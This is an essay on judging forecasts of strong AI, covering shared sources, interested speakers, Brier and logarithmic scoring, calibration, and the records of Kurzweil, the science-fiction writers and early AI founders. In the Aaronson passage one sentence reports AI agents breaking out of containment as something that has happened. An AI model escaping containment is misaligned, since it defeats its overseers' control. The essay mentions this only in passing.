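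Expectations can also affect what kind of AI people build. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that too much research goes into replacing workers and too little into helping them, because of both economic incentives and the culture of computer science. If this is right, some of the progress towards strong AI came about because researchers chose one goal when they could have chosen another.

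### Ten people, one source

Schmidt often passes on what other people in the industry believe. SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* quotes him in April 2025 introducing a prediction with "We believe, as an industry". In the July podcast he called the expectation of superintelligence within a few years the "San Francisco consensus", because it was largely the view of people who work there. In another appearance on the same podcast, also transcribed by Singju Post, he gave "the belief in San Francisco" as two to three years. Although Schmidt is open about his source, someone who hears the date from him, a podcaster and a columnist who listens to both may think that three people reached it independently.

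Suppose an insider is twice as likely to say that strong AI will arrive within five years if that is true as if it is false, and a listener initially gives it a 50% chance. One such statement should raise the listener's estimate to 67%. Ten insiders who reached the same view independently would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the estimate to 99.9%. But if one insider said it and nine people repeated it, the estimate should stay at 67%.

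Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. If n forecasts are equally reliable and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A thousand are worth just under two.

Several of the most striking arguments of November 2026 share a source. The earlier dates from Lifland's team and Cotra's calculation both relied on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which is also the first piece of evidence in Patel's essay on superintelligence. Anyone who read all three saw only one measurement, from inside one company. The people involved also overlap. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, helped Patel research and write the essay. Two months earlier, in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*,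 Patel and Brown, an OpenAI researcher, discussed what progress in mathematics implies about automating AI research.

Some shared sources are much older. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), trace the whole debate to the 1990s, when the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge urged readers to prepare for a "Singularity". The idea may still be true, but agreement among people who grew up with it is weaker evidence than it looks.

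A person who repeats a claim adds evidence if they checked it first and would have dropped it if it had failed. Patel sometimes checks, as when he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing to compare the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, than better designs did. Patel used the result to answer a critic who thought he had skipped over the problem of data.

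### How much to discount an interested speaker

Company leaders have evidence that nobody else has. Patel's essay cites two figures that outsiders didn't have until the companies chose to publish them in September. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers used AI, not how much it helped them.

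In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that readers knew nothing about the model's design, its training or how often it failed. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of automatic proof-checking that would not help outside mathematics. OpenAI's leaders had much better evidence about which explanation was right, and they also had more to gain from the first.

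A motive to exaggerate makes a leader more likely to say strong AI is coming soon when it isn't. Suppose a listener gives strong AI within five years a 30% chance. A leader with nothing to gain would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming by then and 20% of the time if it were not, so hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 63%. A leader with shares to sell might predict it 95% of the time if it were coming by then and 60% of the time if it were not, so the same prediction should raise the estimate only to 40%.

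The leader's motive to say "soon" makes the statement much weaker evidence, but the listener still ends up above 30%. A lower figure would be justified only if the leader were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, which is hard to believe. Drug companies also profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do. Regulators respond by asking for trials, and METR's three months inside Anthropic were a step toward something similar for AI.

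Readers can also discount the dates. In July 2025 Schmidt thought the San Francisco dates were probably off by a factor of one and a half to two, so he would read "three years" as four and a half to six. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which would have worked well over the previous year and a half. Schmidt's factor was a guess and Todd's comes from short-range predictions, so neither is much help in judging a claim that strong AI is five years away.

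Exaggeration doesn't always have a motive. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) attributes unfounded claims about AI partly to deception, but also to badly designed tests and poorly constructed datasets. A leader misled by a bad test is sincere, so looking for a motive won't reveal the error.

### Confident pessimism

Someone who says that strong AI is at least fifty years away is also making a confident forecast. In a 2012 essay, *Overconfident Pessimism*, Luke Muehlhauser described scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict and then told him that some difficult technology was more than fifty years off. If they are that uncertain, they should give a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, and they can't rule out the next few decades.

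Muehlhauser's best example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wright had no motive to be gloomy. Muehlhauser thinks that he was close to the problem, couldn't see a solution, and took his ignorance as evidence that the solution was far away. People may also question such predictions less because "AI will not come soon" sounds like scientific caution, although it can be just as overconfident as "AI will come soon".

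Readers objected that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked his examples. Showing that pessimists are overconfident requires counting the times they were right too, and one reader pointed out that we still don't have economical flying cars. Muehlhauser agreed and withdrew the accusation against the scientists because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out, but the charge of inconsistency still holds. Some pessimism is well founded, such as pessimism about perpetual motion machines, which physics rules out. A pessimist about strong AI needs a reason of that sort, or at least a model of the obstacles.

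Marcus's response to Schmidt shows how badly a confident dismissal can turn out. In a July 2025 interview, Schmidt said AI systems that were "world class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Ten months after the interview, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In September 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

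A strict grader could still object that September was two months too late and that Schmidt never said what makes a mathematician world-class. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, as the best mathematicians do. But these objections only affect whether Schmidt was entirely or mostly right, and "pure fantasy" was wrong in either case. Todd was also wrong, having given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, but his forecast allowed for the possibility and can be scored.

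Schmidt's success doesn't make him a reliable guide. SAN reported his April prediction that AI would replace most programmers within a year, and that prediction failed. Marcus has had successes too. He predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025, and jessicata's list, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks this correct. Denrell and Fang's result is a good reason to judge both men on all their predictions.

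Some pessimists avoid being proved wrong by changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would have named events such as AI agents breaking out of containment and solving Millennium Prize problems as warning signs. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains that some people reply that nobody ever doubted it, then name something else that would change their minds. He doesn't identify these people, and sceptics who never proposed the original tests haven't changed their position by rejecting them. But someone who did propose them and sees no need to reconsider was expressing sentiment, by the same rule that applies to an optimist who keeps postponing a predicted date.

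Confident pessimism can also bring a commentator an audience. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the claims of a prominent critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% the following year, to $201 billion, and its operating profit grew 20%.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

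Patel accepts that AI has done best where answers are easy to check, and argues that AI research is mostly like that. Mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, which it can measure. Progress in AI has also come from persistence and combining known ideas, and AI is very good at both. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Because methods invented for one task have usually worked on others, he thinks the gains would spread to skills AI still lacks.

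One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel answered with several candidates, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a system trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would also be good tests of his own view. If AI takes over most research at the leading companies and new models still learn unfamiliar games far more slowly than people do, he is wrong about how far the gains spread. He is wrong about the earlier step, AI overtaking human researchers, if the best of them are still clearly ahead at the end of 2028. In 2025 he also gave a median date of 2028 for AI that could do his business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. That task is much messier than a proof, so if AI were still failing at it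 in 2030, that would be useful evidence against his view.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to know how institutions could safely make the trials faster.

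Their position has no date or quantity, so it is harder to refute than Patel's. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, gives a rough timescale of decades for transformative effects. A large change in output or employment within a year or two of a new capability would be evidence against them, especially if it occurred in hospitals, law firms and government offices that hadn't reorganised. If that happened across most of the economy by the early 2030s, they would be wrong. Slow adoption alone would be weaker evidence for them, since it could also mean that the systems weren't good enough.

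Narayanan and Kapoor also have an interest in their conclusion that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that their essay "AI as Normal Technology" had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done, and that they took this as a signal to write more about AI's future. They renamed their newsletter after the essay and began a book. Their interest is a reason to discount their view, as it would be for a company leader, though much less money is at stake.

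Patel and Kapoor's group could both be right about the economy, since a system can exist for years before organisations make full use of it. They disagree more directly about AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, among which they count research. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the chasm is closing and Patel's argument gets stronger, although hospitals and law firms might still take decades to change.

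## How to score a record of predictions

Many predicted dates for strong AI fall before the early 2030s, so most of the people who chose them will soon have records to grade. A hit rate, like the 48% on the State of AI scorecard, measures how many predictions came true but leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Someone who was 90% sure of an event that never happened made a worse mistake than someone who was 55% sure of it.

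### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score takes confidence into account by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect record scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose five out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance was off by 0.1 on the five that happened and by 0.9 on the five that didn't. The squares of these errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. A forecaster who said 50% every time was always off by 0.5 and scores 0.25, which is better because a lower score means smaller errors.

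The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

Lower is better here too, and the same two forecasters score 1.20 and 0.69. The two rules differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that doesn't happen raises the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so if someone gives strong AI a 100% chance of arriving by some date and is wrong, no later predictions can repair their score. That may be too harsh for ordinary speech, where "certain" rarely means 100%.

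Both rules give forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability b but states p. Their expected Brier penalty is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals b. The expected logarithmic penalty is also smallest there. A rule that used the gap itself instead of its square would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

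### Calibration and Carlini's ranges

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The person who always said 50% was perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Another forecaster might have given 80% to five of the ten events, four of which happened, and 20% to the other five, one of which happened. That record is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better score, 0.16, because the forecaster had some idea which events would happen.

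Checking calibration normally means waiting for outcomes, but sometimes a problem is visible in the forecasts alone. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers roughly 30 questions about where AI would be in 2027 and 2030. Readers were to answer half with a probability and half with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

Three months later, Carlini (2025) published the spread of answers. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them, even though anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100". Over many questions, about 90% of well-calibrated readers' ranges would contain the answer.

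Carlini found that ranges were too narrow throughout the survey, and saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and people who dismiss AI as a fad. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while one cautious reader gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Some ranges for the programming contest ended below the middle of the field, which OpenAI's o1 model had probably already passed when the survey opened.

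The format of the questions probably explains some of this. In an essay on overconfidence, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author note that when researchers ask people for ranges, they almost never find the ranges too wide. When researchers ask how confident people are in particular answers, they do find underconfidence on easy tests. Their explanation is that people asked for a range try to be informative. "Between $2 billion and $20 trillion" is safe but useless, so people give a narrower range that is less likely to be right. If so, some of Carlini's readers were less certain than their ranges implied, and might have given much less than 90% if he had asked how likely the answer was to fall between $300 billion and $500 billion. Their ranges would still mislead anyone who relied on them.

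### When the date has not arrived

A forecast that still has years to run can't have a final score, but each year that passes without strong AI is some evidence about it. Suppose one person gave strong AI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 5%. It didn't arrive, and the first person had given that outcome 10% and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by 9.5 to 1. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now be about 90% confident that the second is the better guide.

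A forecaster who gave strong AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 scores almost as well as one who gave it 5%. The first gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive and the second gave 95%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.06 to 1. Critics sometimes overlook this and treat anyone who mentioned 2025 as refuted, including people who called it a small chance.

The same calculation works before a deadline. Suppose one forecaster gives strong AI a 90% chance of arriving from 2026 to 2030 and a sceptic gives it 5%, with both spreading the probability evenly over the five years. If 2026 ends without it, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.99 to 0.82, or 1.2 to 1. If it still hasn't arrived, the ratio reaches 3.4 to 1 at the end of 2029 and 9.5 to 1 at the end of 2030. Most of the evidence comes near the end, so 2027 is much too early to conclude that the sceptic was right.

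Anthropic said it expected powerful AI by early 2027, while an author at Redwood Research put the chance at about 6%. Anthropic gave no number, but suppose "expected" meant 60%. If the date passes without powerful AI, the evidence will favour the Redwood forecast by 0.94 to 0.40, a little over 2 to 1. If powerful AI arrives in time, the evidence will favour Anthropic's forecast by 0.60 to 0.06, or 10 to 1. The second ratio is larger because 6% is a much bolder forecast than 60%.

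After a missed date, the forecaster's new date should also be consistent with the old forecast. The person who gave 90% by 2025 had only 10 percentage points left for later years and "never" combined. If they now say 90% by the end of 2027, that is consistent only if they had put nine of those ten points on 2026 and 2027. Otherwise they have changed their view of how AI progresses and should say why.

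### Early or wrong in kind?

Strong AI might also arrive a few years after a forecaster's date. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil imagines that a computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor's view implies that Kurzweil's date is off by centuries, if a computer ever passes.

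This is a reasonable defence. Suppose one person in 2015 predicted strong AI by 2025, another predicted 2075, and it arrives in 2029. The actual wait was 14 years, so the first person's estimate was too short by a factor of 1.4 and the second's was too long by a factor of 4.3, even though only the first person's date passed without strong AI arriving. A forecaster who is merely early has predicted the right event and can correct the pace, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do when they estimate how fast events are moving compared with their scenario.

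A prediction can be wrong about timing or wrong about what will happen, and a longer timetable fixes only the first kind of mistake. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made both. In a 2020 comment on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a reader noted that several of the book's software predictions, such as translation apps that people use in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Carbon nanotube computer chips, which Kurzweil expected by 2019, still showed no sign of arriving.

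"I was only early" is an excuse if there is no limit on how late the event can be. Most possible technologies will probably exist one day, so an unlimited grace period would make almost every prediction a success. It is also an excuse if the event gets no closer as time passes. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, so the wait had grown from 10 years to 13.

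The defence is weakest when the date was the useful part of the prediction. Kurzweil says he began forecasting because most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because they don't work. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) points out that a business that relied on his dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble. A worker deciding whether to retrain, or a government deciding when to pass a law, would have a similar problem if the predicted date for strong AI was wrong by ten years.

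### Kurzweil's grades

In early 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said that his 1999 book had made 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102 were correct or essentially correct. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book and put 127 of them in those two groups. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, so some of the successes he counted depended on new forecasts. One of these predictions was that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion operations a second, by 2009. IBM was building such a machine for 2012.

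Stuart Armstrong divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate some or all of them independently, from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine assessors rated statements "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia. *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at self-assessment. In 2020 Armstrong's volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which scored much lower.

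| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, for various years | 7% |

Most of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 is about what his words meant. He predicted that people would "typically" have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this essentially correct by picturing someone at a desk and counting the phone, camera, music player, headset and printer, some of which contain more than one computer. His evidence that computers were "commonly embedded in clothing" included a jacket with extra pockets for gadgets.

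He also marked himself correct for predicting that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. IEEE Spectrum responded by citing a 2008 market survey, which projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

The same article suggests a good test for generous readings, which is whether the prediction, read that way, was already true when the speaker made it. If it was, the speaker predicted nothing. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which a friendly reader could take to mean that people would carry phones and other small devices. But many people in his audience already carried them.

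### How predictions get onto the list

Kurzweil complained that his critics chose which predictions to discuss. One critic listed only eight of his 147 predictions, three accurate and five false. He was right to object, because a few chosen failures don't show how often he fails.

Lists of failed AI predictions have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people each give a different breakthrough a 10% chance, and all of them are perfectly calibrated. About 900 of the breakthroughs won't happen, and a website could list 900 people who had made no mistake. Even a list that includes successes may collect mainly the claims that got the most attention. It may also misstate a claim. AGIRecord, an anonymous public collection, marks Kurzweil as mistaken for saying that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. But he predicted that a computer would pass in 2029, the date in his bet with Kapor.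 For 2019, he predicted in his 1999 book only that there would be reports of computers passing, in tests that would not satisfy knowledgeable observers.

A forecaster's admirers can pick out the correct predictions and ignore the rest. Luu observes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to talk about, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480.

Easy predictions can improve a record too. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, and one of Armstrong's graders marked this as false. Kurzweil also predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which the grader had to mark as true. The two predictions give a hit rate of 50%, although the only interesting one was wrong.

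The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 public bets, according to Luu, largely by betting against people with extreme opinions. He offered odds of 1 to 100 on one of them. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but his method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Graders can allow for easy predictions by comparing each forecaster with a baseline, such as what a sensible outsider would have said at the time:

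skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

In the ten-event example, with 50% as the baseline, the forecaster who said 80% and 20% has a skill of 0.36, and the one who always said 90% has −0.64. A prediction that everyone would have made adds almost nothing to the score. The hard part is choosing the baseline, because an event often looks obvious after it happens.

Predictions that depend on one another also make a record look longer than it is. Somebody who expects computing to keep getting cheaper can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and phones, but these predictions will probably all succeed or all fail. As with forecasters who share a source, twenty such predictions may provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. In the 2020 grading, all the volunteers agreed that five of Kurzweil's statements were flatly false, but all five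 depended on convincing virtual reality, so one large mistake was counted five times.

Most near-term forecasts of strong AI depend on AI continuing to improve at its recent rate. Someone who predicts superhuman coding, automated research and mass unemployment by 2030 may therefore have made only one independent prediction. If all three happen, they deserve credit for one good judgement about the pace of progress, plus some for foreseeing how far it would spread.

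### Karnofsky against Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check whether people have always been bad at predicting the distant future, a common reason for ignoring forecasts of strong AI. To avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, he picked the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that their record was mediocre but far from hopeless.

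Luu looked at people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those with enough predictions to grade, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu also accused Karnofsky of "rounding up".

The accusation is partly about near misses. Karnofsky's hit rate excludes every prediction that Arb called ambiguous or a near miss. Luu would exclude the ambiguous ones but count near misses as misses. Arb put both in one category, so the last column below counts them all as misses, which is harsher than Luu's rule.

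| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if all of these are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Near misses therefore account for at most nine percentage points, and the three writers still do several times better than Luu's futurists. Luu accepts that they are well ahead even under the stricter rule.

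Another part of the gap comes from what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as correct a claim that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu would not grade this, because it is true whatever happens. Luu also rejects statements that an existing trend will become somewhat more important, such as the claim that the effects of pollution would grow more apparent. This strictness is sensible for vague remarks, but it gives forecasters no credit for expressing honest doubt with "may", and the grader mainly sees the statements they were most confident about.

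The two reviews also chose different people. One covered futurists, who make a living from striking visions. The other, by Arb, covered Karnofsky's three, who were famous for their stories, but graded only their non-fiction. Even under strict grading, Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions from 2004. But Yegge was writing about his own field and mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and Luu had picked him from memory as someone with a good record.

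Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are a better comparison because Karnofsky and Luu used the same ratings. Karnofsky reported that ratings of "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. Even so, he placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because the predictions were bold. Luu replied that a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. Luu also argued that adding up ratings doesn't show how many predictions came true, especially because volunteers could skip some. Averaging the ratings for each prediction gives only 3 "true" predictions out of 105, and 32 "false" ones.

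Luu is right that the share of ratings and the share of predictions are different quantities. But skipped statements matter less here than they did for 2009, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement. Luu's average is also very strict, because a prediction no longer counts as true if 29 volunteers say "true" and five say "false". Counting a prediction as true when "true" was its most common rating gives 14 of the 105, or 13%, which is still a poor record. Luu also has a good answer to the point about boldness. Kurzweil's successes on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull, such as the absence of a giant economic collapse, so they don't show that his bold method works.

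The remaining disagreement is about what the record is for. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say interesting things about the distant future that have a reasonable chance of being right, so he deliberately ignored how confident they had been. Confidence matters a lot in scoring *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate, which Karnofsky thinks is respectable. But Luke Muehlhauser reads the book as expressing 90–95% confidence in them. At 90%, that record has a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for assigning every forecast 50%.

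Luu was looking for methods that deserve trust, so a lucky success counts for little. Dixon correctly predicted that software would stay full of bugs, but his explanation was that programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips, and such rewriting causes hardly any bugs.

Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasters should do better than the science-fiction writers, because they spend far longer studying the evidence and practise putting probabilities on their beliefs. Luu answers that a probability is only as reliable as the forecaster's understanding of the subject. In the Open Philanthropy model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Luu objects that someone without deep expertise in chips estimated that input.

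Karnofsky's standard is right for someone deciding whether to take early strong AI seriously at all, since even a 30% chance of something so important deserves attention. Someone who has to act by a particular year needs a standard closer to Luu's. Arb's data are of little use for applying that stricter standard, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in an average one. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated, as a forecast of strong AI by a given year would be. Arb marked 11 of those correct, 7 incorrect and 7 ambiguous or near misses.

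### A procedure for any forecaster

1. Choose the source before looking at the results, such as one book or every interview from one year, and list all the predictions in it. Merge those that will succeed or fail together. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades*, a project that scored stock-market commentators, suggests a minimum of about 20 reasonably independent forecasts over at least two years. With 20 coin flips, anything from 6 to 14 heads would be unremarkable.
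2. Write down what each prediction meant to an ordinary listener at the time. Drop any that were already true or that no outcome could contradict, and report how many you dropped.
3. Use the forecaster's own probabilities. If there are none, try 60%, 75% and 90%, and see whether your verdict changes.
4. Work out the Brier score, then do the same for what a sensible outsider would have said. A forecaster who doesn't beat the outsider has shown no special skill.
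5. For dates that haven't arrived, compare the probabilities that rival forecasters gave to what has happened so far.
6. Record late arrivals separately, with a limit that you set in advance. A quarter of the original wait is generous: five years for a 20-year prediction and six months for a two-year one.
7. Ask somebody who dislikes your conclusion to grade the same list, and publish both sets of grades.

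## How predictions made before 2022 turned out

Surveys and large collections of predictions suggest that optimism about strong AI was less widespread than the few forecasts critics often quote imply, and that by 2022 many researchers were too pessimistic. The quoted forecasts date from the 1960s, when some of the field's founders confidently expected strong AI within a generation. Critics remember these forecasts because they failed, so they are a poor sample of what researchers believed.

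### Four early forecasters

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960. Simon reprinted the essay in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), so people often give the deadline as 1985 instead of 1980, but the prediction had not come true by either date.

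Simon did not expect people to run out of work. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's essay reasons from comparative advantage. Suppose a machine keeps accounts 100 times as fast as a person and lays bricks twice as fast. A firm with only a few machines should use them for the accounts and hire people to lay bricks, even though the machines are better at both. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people at every task. That is fair as far as jobs are concerned, but Simon also said that machines would be technologically capable of any work, and in 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room.

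Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was "convinced" that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed between 1992 and 1997.

Minsky may never have made his most famous prediction. In a 1970 *Life* article about a robot called Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years (Darrach 1970). Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". His denial is weak evidence by itself because the prediction is embarrassing, but the article has other faults. Darrach misspelled the robot's name,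 called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. A fair assessment of Minsky's record should leave out this prediction and use his 1967 statement, which was also a poor forecast.

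The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to making a proper forecast, because he gave an event, a deadline and a rough probability. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did. If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36 (lower is better), while a 90% forecast would have scored 0.81.

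Good's changes to his predicted date are a worse sign than the fact that he was wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 he had changed his guess to 1994, give or take ten years. That was 24 years away, so the wait he expected had grown by eight years after eight years of research.

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, so by 2028, and he may still turn out to be right. Readers disagree about whether he meant machines that think as well as people or only affordable computers with as much processing power as a brain. If he meant the first, and strong AI arrives in 2030, as Patel expects, his date will have been only two years too early.

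His earlier predictions assumed large, well-funded efforts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls thinking in the 1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could succeed in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought a supercomputer with enough power was about 20 years away, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. Nobody made either effort, so neither date counts as a failed prediction.

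| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 (reprinted 1965) | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 (or 1985) | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | Missed |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 (disputed) | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, if he said it |
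| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence | 2028 | Open |

### What other researchers thought

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published the results. About 27% expected it within 20 years, the same horizon Simon had given in 1960, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) adds that nobody had an objective basis for such a forecast.

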